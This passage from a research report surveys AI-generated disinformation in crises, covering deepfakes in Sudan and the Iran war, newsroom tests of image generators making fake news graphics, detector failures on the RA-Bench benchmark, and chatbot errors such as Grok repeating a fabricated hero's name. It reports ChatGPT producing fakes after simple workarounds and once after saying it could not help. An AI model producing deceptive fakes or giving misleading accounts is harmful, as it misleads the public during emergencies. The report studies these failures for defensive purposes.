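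The list is good evidence that people have used AI after many kinds of event and in several countries. It cannot show how much of the false content was synthetic, because a crisis qualifies if researchers found any AI content at all. A riot with three AI posters among 10,000 false posts would count the same as a war in which half the false videos were synthetic. Image generators are now so easy to use that somebody will probably try one after almost any major event, so the list could keep growing even if AI's share of false content stayed tiny.

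Showing that AI content had an effect is harder still, because it requires estimating what would have happened without AI. Horton's summary says that AI content encouraged real-world violence in some instances. But in Southport, the AI songs and pictures circulated alongside typed claims that had a much larger audience, so any effect they had is hard to separate from the effect of those claims. The 25 interviews can explain how the tactics work, and the simulation can reveal gaps in official plans, but neither measures what the public saw or did.

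Stockwell says in Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* that AI tools produced only about 4 to 5 per cent of the disinformation in the European elections, and that there was no evidence that AI directly influenced election results.

### Real videos that people took for fakes

AI can also cause confusion where nobody has used it. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied the civil war in Sudan, which began in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by a general known as Hemedti. Most of the false content was text or material taken out of context, and there were few confirmed deepfakes. But early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hemedti was dead and that any video of him was AI-made. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports surveyed people about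 the rumour. Among the 378 who had seen a video of him since hearing it, 52.6 per cent believed the video was real, and 47.4 per cent disbelieved it or were unsure.

Some of the doubters may not have blamed AI, because there were also stories about a body double and a twin. Still, the result suggests that many people overestimated how much was fake, in a country where deepfakes were rare.

In a second case from Sudan, by contrast, the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an embarrassing leaked recording of himself as AI-generated in July 2023, although it was authentic. His attempt to claim the liar's dividend failed. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments under his post and found that 91.4 per cent distrusted his explanation, while 1.9 per cent accepted it. Some commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate the overlapping voices and local slang, and others thought Ardol untrustworthy.

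Mohamed compared this with a recording that really was fake, in which the head of the army seemed to order an attack on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82.1 per cent expressed distrust of the post, but only about 10 per cent of the reasons given were about AI. Commenters objected far more often to the person who had shared it. Some believed the recording was genuine and defended the order. The commenters had mostly reached the right conclusion without recognising that the recording was fake, so a better fake from a source they liked might have convinced them.

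The evidence that people exaggerate AI's role is mixed. Comments come only from people who cared enough to reply, and Mohamed had to interpret what many of them meant. The Sudanese results also fit a simpler explanation, that people call a recording fake when they dislike what it shows. Similarly, during the Iran war, users supported a rumour that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead by claiming that real footage of him was AI-generated.

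### Who the posters are

Whether AI mainly benefits bad actors depends on who posts the synthetic content, and none of these counts sorts crisis posts by type of author. Drolsbach and colleagues estimated the politics of accounts from the American public figures they followed, on a scale from −1 (Democrat) to +1 (Republican). Accounts that posted AI content averaged 0.27 and other accounts 0.19. The difference is small, and the researchers could calculate scores for only a third of the posts. Accounts that posted AI content also appeared less often in the data, 1.44 times each compared with 2.43 for the rest. If a few very active people were producing the AI posts, they would appear more often, unless they were using many accounts.

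FDD's *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), from a Washington think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Iran, asserts that networks linked to the Iranian government produced most of the AI videos about the 2026 war. A week later, EDMO described a more mixed group. Pro-Iran accounts exaggerated Iran's missile strikes, pro-Israel accounts mocked the Iranian army, and many others supported neither side and wanted advertising money. An account that supports Iran may also have no connection with its government. Proving FDD's claim would require tracing a representative sample of the videos to their makers, which is slow even for a single video.

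Those who spread a fake did not necessarily make it. The pro-Kremlin network Pravda shared the AI image of a Bondi survivor, but this does not establish who generated it. In Bulgaria, according to EDMO, the network began spreading false claims after AI images of a seized Ukrainian shipment of cash and gold were already circulating. It was publishing about 6,000 articles a month in Bulgarian, though this does not show how many people read them.

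Evidence of a state's involvement varies widely in strength. Timing can be strong evidence, as in the Evin prison case, but often the main clue is whose interests the message serves. During the Iran war, AI-generated TikTok videos showed "Ukrainian soldiers" complaining that Kyiv had sent 300 troops to the Persian Gulf. EDMO attributes these videos to Russian propaganda. The accounts were new and the story suited Moscow, but someone seeking views could also have made the videos.

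### Posting for money

Engagement farmers don't need to care about the crisis. X shares revenue with popular accounts, and advertising networks pay websites for visitors, so a frightening picture earns money whether or not it is true. Ward (2026), in *misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war*, names both states and individuals seeking clicks and revenue as sources of false content.

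AI cuts the cost of making each fake. Suppose a page earns a dollar per thousand views and its owner values an hour's work at 12 dollars. A fake that takes an hour to make by hand needs 12,000 views to cover that labor, while one that takes a minute needs only 200. The owner can post dozens and wait for one to succeed. Reposting an old clip costs about as little, if one fits the story.

In the first week of the war, X's head of product announced that anyone who posted AI videos of armed conflict without labelling them would lose their share of revenue for 90 days. The company evidently thought money was driving some of these posts. But the rule covered only AI videos, so an account could post old footage instead and keep earning revenue.

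The evidence for a commercial motive is usually indirect. For Channel3Now, the site that repeated the false Southport name, the evidence was the service its owners had used to set it up. The Independent reports an estimate of 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages, many with little or no human oversight, but the estimate does not account for how many readers each site has. Facebook lists the countries where the managers of many pages are located, which can reveal that a supposedly local news page is run from abroad, like the "Australian" one run from Sri Lanka. Location alone does not prove a motive, but it is hard to see why someone abroad would invent Australian crash scenes except for the income.

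### Jokers and bystanders

Some of the most successful false posts came from people who were joking or experimenting. We know this mainly because they admitted it, as the maker of the Maduro picture did. In March 2026 a satirical account on Threads, with no need for AI, invented a post in which Keir Starmer threatened to expel American forces from British bases. Other users copied it to X, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, where it drew millions of views, and the account later said it was a spoof.

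Some fakes are hard to assign to one kind of poster. In March 2024 a member of the public in Sudan made an AI recording of Hemedti conspiring with civilian politicians, which Mohamed cites as an example of fakes made as satire or to raise awareness. Although the recording had been declared AI-generated, other people later shared it as authentic. So did the state broadcaster on national television, which helped it reach people who believed it.

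## Tests of how quickly fakes are made and whether people and detectors spot them

Timelines and counts include only the fakes that somebody noticed. In a controlled test, researchers choose the requests and keep every result, so they can also count the refusals and the fakes that fooled everyone. But test fakes seldom reach people who are anxiously looking for news.

### How long a fake takes to make

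Published tests usually record whether an AI tool made a fake, not how long the whole job took. *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT* (Sommerhalder, 2026) comes closest. It reports a test in which AI took only seconds to produce fake items attributed to real Swiss news outlets. But a person also has to think of the fake, discard failed attempts and write a caption.

Real incidents give rough upper limits on how long it takes to make and post a fake. The picture of Maduro in custody took at most about 20 minutes, and the Evin prison video took at most about 48, unless its makers had prepared it before the strike. The nearest figure for a written article is the 26 minutes Channel3Now took to produce its Southport story, which a person may have written without AI.

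The cost of making a fake is also hard to estimate. Google and ByteDance sell fast, low-priced image generators for customers who want large numbers of pictures, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*. An *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, has no charge per picture, but the user pays for the hardware and electricity. The cost of a usable fake depends on how many attempts the user throws away, which a price list does not show.

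Because each attempt takes little effort, users can also improve a picture by revising it, for example by asking the tool to correct one garbled sign and leave the rest alone. Some generators can keep the same faces across many pictures (Google advertises up to five people for one of its models), so several invented photographs of an event can seem to confirm each other.

### What an hour saved is worth

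Suppose a forged photograph takes 60 minutes to make by hand and 2 minutes with AI. The 58 minutes saved are 97 per cent of the wait if the police publish the missing fact after one hour, but 8 per cent if they publish it after twelve hours.

The effect on the audience differs even more between a short wait and a long one. Suppose the forger starts work when the event happens and the picture's half-life is two hours, as in the invented market attack. If the fact comes out after one hour, the handmade picture is only just ready, while the AI picture has already had 28 per cent of its lifetime views. If the fact comes out after twelve hours, the handmade picture has had 97.8 per cent of its views and the AI picture 98.4 per cent.

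In those twelve hours, however, the same forger could make 12 pictures by hand or 360 with AI. If each picture has a one-in-a-hundred chance of going viral, independently of the others, the chance that at least one goes viral rises from 11 to 97 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because similar pictures compete for the same viewers and a platform may suspend an account that posts hundreds of them.

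Speed therefore matters most when facts take about as long to arrive as a fake takes to make by hand. When they take a day or more, as the Southport suspect's name did, the number of fakes AI can produce and how little skill it requires matter more. Someone who cannot use editing software might never finish the forgery by hand.

### How often the tools refuse

Refusals could cancel some of these gains. In August 2026 the German newsroom CORRECTIV published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI, the four most used AI tools in Germany. Its reporters asked each tool for a graphic that looked like a post from a real news outlet and carried a false claim. They used eight claims, including that the German chancellor had resigned.

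Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* reports that ChatGPT made most of the fakes at once and the rest after simple workarounds, and that its fakes were the most convincing. In one case ChatGPT wrote that it could not help with such a graphic, then produced it anyway. It imitated German outlets but not the *New York Times* or the BBC. Gemini imitated those two, but with visible errors in the text. Copilot complied but always added a small "AI-Generated" label. Meta AI made a graphic only once, and left out the false claim.

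CORRECTIV cautions that other claims or outlets could have produced different results. But people were already using such graphics outside tests. In late July, after an attack on Berlin's Christopher Street Day parade, a fake report from *Tagesschau*, Germany's main television news programme, spread on four platforms. The report, apparently made with ChatGPT, alleged a Russian link to the attack. The claim fits in one typed sentence, so AI's contribution was to make it look like it came from a trusted newsroom.

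NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (October 2026) covers requests for false pictures of candidates in the American midterm elections. Its *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*, from December, covers requests for fake front pages of real newspapers. In what seems to be the same test, ChatGPT produced 33 fake front pages from 36 requests, according to Tremolada's *ChatGPT ha creato 33 false prime pagine su 36 richieste* (2026). One fake front page of the Italian newspaper *la Repubblica* reported that the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, had announced the closure of American military bases in Europe, and it carried the names of two of the paper's real journalists.

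The table lists these results alongside two tests from 2024, one by NewsGuard and one in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*.

| Tester and date | Request | Tool | Fakes produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024 | Election disinformation | Several, including Midjourney and ChatGPT Plus | 41% |
| NewsGuard, 2024 | Pictures supporting 20 false news stories | Grok | 80% |
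| | | Midjourney | 45% |
| | | OpenAI's DALL-E | 10% |
| NewsGuard, October 2026 | False pictures of American candidates | OpenAI's new generator | 80% |
| Tremolada, December 2026 | Newspaper front pages with false claims | ChatGPT | 92% (33 of 36) |

OpenAI's tools appear to produce fakes much more readily than before. The requests differed from test to test, so the figures of 10 and 92 per cent are not directly comparable, but a change of policy probably explains part of the rise. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that OpenAI loosened its restrictions on images in 2025. It also describes a test of six generators, in which researchers asked for pictures of 15 public figures at a protest. Grok had no apparent limits. OpenAI's own products differed, as ChatGPT allowed about half of the figures while Sora, the company's video app, was highly restrictive.

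*KI-Modelle widersprechen Wahlmythen* (Wannenmacher, 2026) summarises a study by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. The study found that text chatbots rejected well-known conspiracy theories about elections, though they often got details wrong, while image generators still produced convincing election fakes. A chatbot can recognise an old conspiracy theory from its training data, but that data won't include a rumour that is ten minutes old. Refusal rates for familiar falsehoods may therefore be a poor predictor of how chatbots respond to new ones in the first hours of a crisis.

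Refusals also apply only to services that a company runs itself. Someone with the right hardware can run an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, without that moderation. Refusals by popular chatbots may therefore stop casual users in a hurry, but they are less of an obstacle to an organised group that has prepared.

### Real crisis videos and generated copies

The effect of a fast fake depends partly on whether viewers recognise it. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test called RA-Bench from 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, public emergencies and similar events. They gave the first frame of each clip and a text description to AI video generators, which produced fake footage continuing from that frame. This imitates a plausible deception, such as someone taking a real picture of a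 flooded street and generating a video of a wave that never hit it.

Four open-source generators and five closed-source ones, which are commercial products with private code and weights, produced 16,056 fake clips. If the researchers tried all nine generators on every real clip, 414 of a possible 16,470 fakes are missing. Even if the commercial generators refused to make all 414, their refusal rate would be under 5 per cent. The true rate could be higher if the team had already dropped real clips that the generators would not accept.

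Reviewers who did not know where the clips came from judged whether each was real or generated. They recognised 68.6 per cent of the fakes made with open-source generators but only 52.9 per cent of those made with closed-source ones. For two commercial generators, they recognised 45.1 per cent of the fakes from Kling and 40.7 per cent of those from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

These percentages cover only the generated clips. A reviewer who called every clip fake would score 100 per cent, so a fair test of skill would also measure the share of real clips that reviewers accepted as real. The results are still consistent with a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, cited by LeeYouk (2026) in *Unspectacular Feed*, which found that people did not detect deepfakes significantly better than chance, although training and some forms of assistance helped.

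A model rated most AI posts in the X data as implausible. The reviewers of RA-Bench had a harder task in one respect, because they judged the clips blind. Viewers on social media can also consider the account, the caption and the replies, any of which may expose a fake or make it more believable.

### Why the detectors failed

Liang and colleagues tested three families of software on the same material, and each needs its own measure. Traditional detectors give every clip a score, so the researchers report the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "generated" score than a randomly chosen real clip. Random guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Seven such detectors had scored between 67.6 and 98.6 per cent on older public tests. On RA-Bench, their averages for the different generators fell to between 43.9 and 57.3 per cent.

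The second family is general AI models that can process video, such as Google's Gemini, and have no special training for this task. Liang and colleagues report each model's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of real clips it labelled real and the share of fakes it labelled fake. A model that always gives the same answer gets 50 per cent. On 633 fakes that all five reviewers had taken for real, Gemini scored 54.7 per cent with one prompting method and 54.5 per cent with another.

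The researchers conclude that videos which fool people are also hard for software to detect. The traditional detectors averaged 47.5 per cent on those 633 fakes, but that is within the range of their averages on RA-Bench as a whole. The detectors may fail on most of the benchmark's fakes, whether or not people find them convincing.

The third family consists of AI models that developers have trained further to detect generated video. BusterX++ had only a 4.1 to 9.1 per cent *detection rate*, the share of fakes that a model flags. Skyra's performance fell when the researchers labelled the video frames with numbers instead of times. These labels have nothing to do with whether a video is real, so Skyra had probably learned to rely on incidental features of its training material as well as on signs of forgery.

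Fakes built from real frames were harder for these models to detect. They caught 70.5 per cent of the fakes made from text alone, 42.7 per cent of those that began with a real frame, and 28.3 per cent of those that began and ended with real frames. This is worrying for breaking events, because a forger can use the first genuine photograph as the starting frame.

### What resharing does to a fake

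Platforms compress and resize videos when people share them, which can remove the small traces that detectors look for. Liang and colleagues simulated this process and ran the specially trained models again. Under the fullest version of the simulation, the average share of fakes the models caught fell from 46.0 to 1.4 per cent.

The fall is too large to dismiss, but it comes from a simulation in which the researchers processed the files themselves. They did not follow clips across real platforms, where a video uploaded once may lose much less detail than one that has passed through several apps. The average also covers only two models, in five set-ups.

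The detection rate also excludes real clips. A model that labels every blurry video real would catch almost no fakes, but it would never label real footage fake. That would be a serious failure, but it differs from being unable to tell real video from fake, and a developer might partly fix it by making the model more likely to label poor-quality video fake. Newsrooms can also use other evidence, such as the invisible watermark that helped expose the Maduro picture.

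### First impressions after a correction

A fake may still affect what people think after they learn it is false. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. In a 1994 study, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of short reports about a warehouse fire, much as news arrives during a breaking event. One report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did so less often when the reports offered another cause, such as arson.

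This is a particular problem when little confirmed information is available, because the person correcting a rumour often has nothing to put in its place. When Merseyside Police finally rejected the false name for the Southport suspect, the law still barred them from giving the real one. Fake pictures of a real event may be easier to correct once there is a genuine photograph to replace them.

The effect is a reason to worry about false content that arrives first, but not necessarily about how early it arrives. In the warehouse study, readers saw the correction only minutes after the false report, and the effect still appeared. Posting a fake an hour earlier mainly increases the number of people who see it before any correction. The readers also had no personal stake in the fire, and they saw only text, so the study does not show whether a synthetic video leaves a stronger impression than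 a typed rumour.

### What labels do

Platforms can label AI content to warn viewers before they form a false impression. Research that LeeYouk reviews distinguishes labels that describe how a post was made from labels that warn it may mislead. In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. But a label that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with the posts, and warnings about harm were better at discouraging sharing.

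Labelling AI images can also mislead people. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels lowered belief in false claims illustrated with AI images. But participants also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims that came with a labelled AI image. They seem to have treated the presence or absence of a label as evidence of whether the claim was true.

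That side effect matters in a crisis because so much false content is recycled, and it matters more because platforms miss many fakes. In an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded content that carried standard signals of its AI origin, and the platforms labelled only 61 per cent of it. Of the deepfakes that experts had identified on politically or socially risky subjects, 33 per cent had a platform label.

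A rough calculation shows how the benefit of labelling could disappear. Suppose AI accounts for a quarter of false posts, roughly the estimate for fact-checks about the 2026 Iran war, and platforms label a third of the AI posts. Labels then appear on about 8 per cent of false posts. If all posts get equal audiences and the missing label makes people more inclined to believe the other 92 per cent, an increase in belief about a tenth as large as the drop on labelled posts would cancel the benefit. Nobody has measured these effects during a breaking event, so labels could either reduce or increase overall belief in false posts.

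Relying on users to label their own content also puts honest users at a disadvantage to deceivers. Across 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, even when the disclosure was voluntary. One magazine designer whom LeeYouk interviewed had used AI to extend pictures to fit a page but had not disclosed it, fearing that viewers would assume the whole post was artificial and scroll past.

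More detailed labels might help, but there is little evidence. LeeYouk built a social media feed that shows which parts of a picture AI produced and why, then had 15 viewers assess posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The viewers used the extra information, but even when they approved of a disclosure, they did not always trust what the picture showed. In the first minutes after an attack, few people are likely to read about how a picture was made.

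### Does the liar's dividend pay?

Liars benefit from dismissing real evidence as fake, an effect called the liar's dividend, only if other people believe them or at least become unsure. Attempts are easy to find. PolitiFact noted in its review of the 2024 American election that some politicians had blamed AI instead of using it, but this does not show that voters accepted the excuse.

In the best-known experiments on false claims of misinformation, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno told more than 15,000 Americans about political scandals, then showed some of them a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. The statement increased support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but generally did not when it was a video. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video became cheap, so politicians may now find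 video easier to dismiss.

The two Sudanese cases suggest that whether people believe a recording is fake also depends on who says so. Mubarak Ardol had an obvious motive to lie about his leaked recording, and few commenters believed him. The rumour that Hemedti's videos were AI-made was more widely believed. It came from his enemies during a war, when few people could check it. People may doubt a politician in visible trouble who calls a recording fake, but believe their own side when it says the same about an opponent's.

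People could also lose trust more generally without anybody making such a claim. One participant in LeeYouk's interviews, who had struggled to correct a parent for sharing fabricated footage, increasingly assumed that content was synthetic. LeeYouk also suggests that spectacular AI scenes of war may make genuine footage look unimpressive by comparison. Both ideas are plausible, but a single interview cannot show how common this loss of trust is.

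Unreliable detectors could make real evidence even easier to dismiss. Suppose a quarter of 1,000 clips from an attack are AI-generated, and a detector correctly classifies 55 per cent of each kind, which is close to Gemini's balanced accuracy on the fakes that fooled every reviewer. It would flag about 138 of the 250 fakes and 338 of the 750 real clips. About 71 per cent of the clips it flags would be real, and anyone who wanted to deny what those real clips show could cite the detector.

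## What chatbots say while an event is still unfolding

A chatbot can mislead people about an attack even when its developer wants accurate answers and the user wants to know what happened. If such errors are common, they weaken the beneficiary claim, because they cause harm that no bad actor planned.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose that, an hour after the invented market attack, someone asks a chatbot who the attacker was. The chatbot's training data stop before the attack, so it turns the question into a query and sends it to a search engine.

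The search engine finds few good pages. The police statement gives no name, so it may match a question about the attacker's identity less well than the posts about an asylum seeker do. The model then writes an answer from the text of the few top-ranked pages. No step checks the claim with the police. The user gets one confidently worded paragraph, whereas a list of search results would at least have shown that one source was official.

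*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much chatbots' accuracy on current news depends on web search. Over 14 days in February 2026, the researchers gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about each day's BBC News stories. The chatbots answered 88 per cent correctly, and the best exceeded 95 per cent. Of the 1,497 errors, 38.8 per cent occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and 32.7 per cent because it found a related page with different details. Only 3.3 per cent occurred because it misread the right page. When the researchers switched off web search for the questions about the United States and Canada, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

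Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a chatbot that was asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7 per cent, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10 to 12 per cent, and answered 10. In a breaking event, a chatbot could similarly rely on a related page with different details, such as an early casualty count or a report of a similar attack last year.

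These scores come from favourable conditions. When the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day check, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points. More importantly, every question had an answer in a published BBC article, so the test does not measure how chatbots perform before a reliable source has reported the fact.

### Questions that contain a mistake

People who have already seen a rumour may build it into their question, for example by asking why an asylum seeker attacked the market. Suzgun and colleagues tested this by changing one detail in real news stories and adding the option "insufficient information to answer". One question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, California. A tempting wrong option listed the nine people killed, six friends and three guides.

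The four chatbots in this test had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary questions. On questions altered to include a false detail, Grok 4 scored 70 per cent and GPT-5 only 19 per cent, close to random guessing. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78 per cent of the false details but scored 46 per cent, so noticing the mistake did not guarantee a correct answer. The test used only 100 altered questions per chatbot, all in English. The researchers had designed them to mislead, so ordinary users' mistakes may cause fewer errors.

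### Grok after the Bondi shooting

Gunmen opened fire at Bondi Beach at 18:40 on 14 December 2025. According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, a viral post then annoyed two X users by praising Ahmed al Ahmed, a bystander who had disarmed one of the gunmen, as representative of Islam. One user asked Grok for the hero's real name, and Grok correctly answered that it was Ahmed. The other then gave Grok a fabricated article about "Edward Crabtree", and Grok wrote that Crabtree had disarmed the gunman and that the prime minister had visited him. It also gave the death toll as four, when the actual toll was 15.

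Information Age dates Grok's first false answer to early Monday morning, perhaps five to twelve hours after the shooting began. Users corrected the chatbot repeatedly, and its answers gradually improved, but it still sometimes named Crabtree. It contradicted a post celebrating Ahmed in one thread and brought up Crabtree to someone asking about a children's book in another. It also misidentified Ahmed as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas.

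When Information Age later asked the question itself, Grok named Ahmed and traced the Crabtree story to the fake site. The times of these later answers are unknown, so it is impossible to tell how many hours the confusion lasted. A chatbot writes each reply from the current conversation and whatever it finds by searching, so correcting it in one thread does not necessarily change what it writes in the next.

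Grok had already given the right name before a user got it to give a false one by supplying a fake article, so missing facts don't fully explain the error. Bad actors contributed to the harm, since somebody had written the article, but most of the people who later asked Grok about the hero presumably just wanted to know who he was. When Information Age asked xAI, which makes Grok, how the errors had happened, it received the reply "Legacy Media Lies", apparently from an automated system.

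### Names, old footage and fake footage

Grok named an innocent man as the suspect after Charlie Kirk's killing in September 2025. At first the FBI had published only pictures of the suspect, so no search could have found the right name, and the only accurate answer was that nobody had identified him.

Questions about footage raise a different problem, because the truth may be available but hard to find. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) describes how people turned to chatbots to check what they were seeing during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. It was during this conflict that Grok mistook the Sudanese airport video for a strike on a Pakistani airbase. The video was old, and the event it showed was no longer unfolding, but a chatbot that searches for the words in the caption will find pages about the airbase and nothing about Sudan.

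The following month, users tagged Grok in more than 100,000 posts about the war between Israel and Iran in its first three days, according to NPR (2025). Grok's replies on X are public, so one wrong answer can mislead everyone who reads the thread. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that Grok's fact-checks were often inaccurate or contradicted each other. Grok said an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv appeared to be real, according to The New Arab's *AI chatbot Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran conflict*. Grok and Perplexity's X account both confirmed a rumour that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran.

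Chatbots can also pass on good information. In the first days of the 2026 war on Iran, Grok repeatedly mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). Factnameh published 92 checks and investigations in the six weeks from 28 February. Grok's mentions show that a small newsroom's work can reach people through a chatbot during a war, but they do not prove that Grok reported that work accurately.

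### Wrong answers and missing answers

Measuring how often chatbots make mistakes requires asking many of them the same questions, because the individual mistakes that get attention are the striking ones. NewsGuard has done this regularly with false claims from the news. NewsGuard (2025) reports that in June 2025 the 11 chatbots it tested repeated the false claim in 28 per cent of answers, gave no real answer in 12 per cent and debunked the claim in 60 per cent. Its headline "fail rate" of 40 per cent includes both the repeated claims and the non-answers.

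That total counts non-answers as failures, which makes sense if the facts are available. NewsGuard chooses claims it can prove false, so a chatbot with good sources could have rejected them. But when nobody has confirmed who the attacker is, declining to name anyone is correct. Of the answers the chatbots did give, about 32 per cent repeated the falsehood. In an earlier version of the conspiracy-theory study described below, FitzGerald and colleagues argue that shutting down a user's questions may do nearly as much damage as endorsing the theory, because it can entrench the belief.

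In August 2025 NewsGuard published results for each chatbot, which it does not usually do. The average rate of false answers was 35 per cent. Euronews (2025) reports that Claude had the lowest rate, 10 per cent, and that Perplexity's had risen the most, from zero a year earlier to 46 per cent. ChatGPT's rate was 40 per cent. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested the same 11 again in May. In August, *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) gave "more than 28%" as the latest quarterly figure, but this may be the January result.

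Other audits count different things as errors. *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (Bersin, 2025) describes an audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC that found problems in 45 per cent of answers about the news. The title overstates the result, because the 45 per cent includes answers with serious sourcing problems as well as those with wrong facts. A study by the company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, also combines different kinds of failure in one figure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36 per cent contained a factual error.

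For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in mid-July 2026 about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them. For each story, NewsGuard asked one neutral question about whether the event had happened and one worded as if it had. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely to leave a falsehood completely unchallenged than search engines, which people would otherwise have used. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links.

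| Audit | Tested | Chatbots | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | June 2025 | 11 | False claims in the news | 28% repeated, 12% not answered |
| Euronews, on NewsGuard's audit | August 2025 | 10 | False claims in the news | 35% repeated |
| EBU and BBC | Published October 2025 | Several | Questions about the news | 45% with a serious problem of any kind |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 11 | 10 false claims in the news | More than 28% repeated |
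| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | 6 | 2,100 questions on same-day news | 12% wrong |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | 4 | More than 3,100, on many topics | Nearly 36% of election answers with a factual error |
| NPR | July 2026 | 6 | 30 on foreign propaganda | About 25% not debunked |

These results do not show a clear improvement over time. NewsGuard's rate was about the same in January 2026 as in June 2025, but the claims tested were different and may have been harder. The low error rate on BBC stories cannot be compared with the others, because most of the questions about them contained no falsehood for the chatbot to repeat.

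NPR's test also shows that a correct warning can come too late in an answer, since someone reading on a phone during an emergency may well stop before reaching it. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR counted such mixed answers as neither successes nor complete failures.

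### Before and after a fact-check

Unlike the earlier tests, Full Fact's (2026) analysis, published in August, compared chatbots' answers to the same questions before and after it published its own articles on the fake content and false claims in question. The chatbots included Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. Multiple models gave false information both times.

This is evidence that publishing a correction does not reliably fix a chatbot's answers, though the correction may still have made the errors much rarer. A chatbot may also miss a new article because the search engine has not yet indexed it or ranks it too low.

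A chatbot's answers can lag behind the facts even when events are moving slowly. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions covered subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. None of the chatbots repeated the main falsehoods on the sensitive subjects, but some presented outdated figures or policies as current.

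For *Just Asking Questions* (2026), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues compared how seven chatbots answered questions about established and developing conspiracy theories in late 2024. The five established theories included the claim that the American government carried out the 9/11 attacks. The four developing theories, some only days or weeks old, included claims that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton and that Donald Trump's allies had rigged the 2024 election. The researchers posed as a "casually curious" user and asked both neutral and leading questions.

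The responses varied greatly by chatbot and theory. Safeguards seemed strongest for theories that were racist or concerned a national trauma such as 9/11. A company can prepare safeguards for those theories, but not for a rumour that does not exist yet. The study also tested old systems, including ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok-2 Mini, so it is weak evidence of how often today's chatbots fail.

### Missing facts or a fault in the model?

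NewsGuard attributed its June 2025 results to that month's news, including the outbreak of the Israel-Iran war and the shooting of two state lawmakers in Minnesota. Reliable information was scarce or late, so the chatbots found the false claims first. If this is right, chatbots fail for the same reason search engines did after the Sutherland Springs shooting.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, tested four chatbots in April 2025 with 13 prompts about Russian disinformation, each asked several times. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, possibly including some of those 21, cited the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, almost always in reply to very specific prompts about details that the mainstream press had not covered. The researchers conclude that gaps in reliable coverage explain these citations better than a successful Russian effort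 to manipulate the chatbots. But they did not vary the amount of coverage themselves, and they could not rule out that the models had made some things up.

Researchers from Factiverse, a Norwegian company that sells fact-checking software, and SimPPL, a research group, attribute the problem to a flaw in how models reason about ideology, "not a real-time data gap". They made this claim in a webinar for EU DisinfoLab, a European organisation that studies disinformation. Factiverse sponsored the webinar, and the main evidence presented was an audit that the company ran with Revontulet, a firm that tracks extremism.

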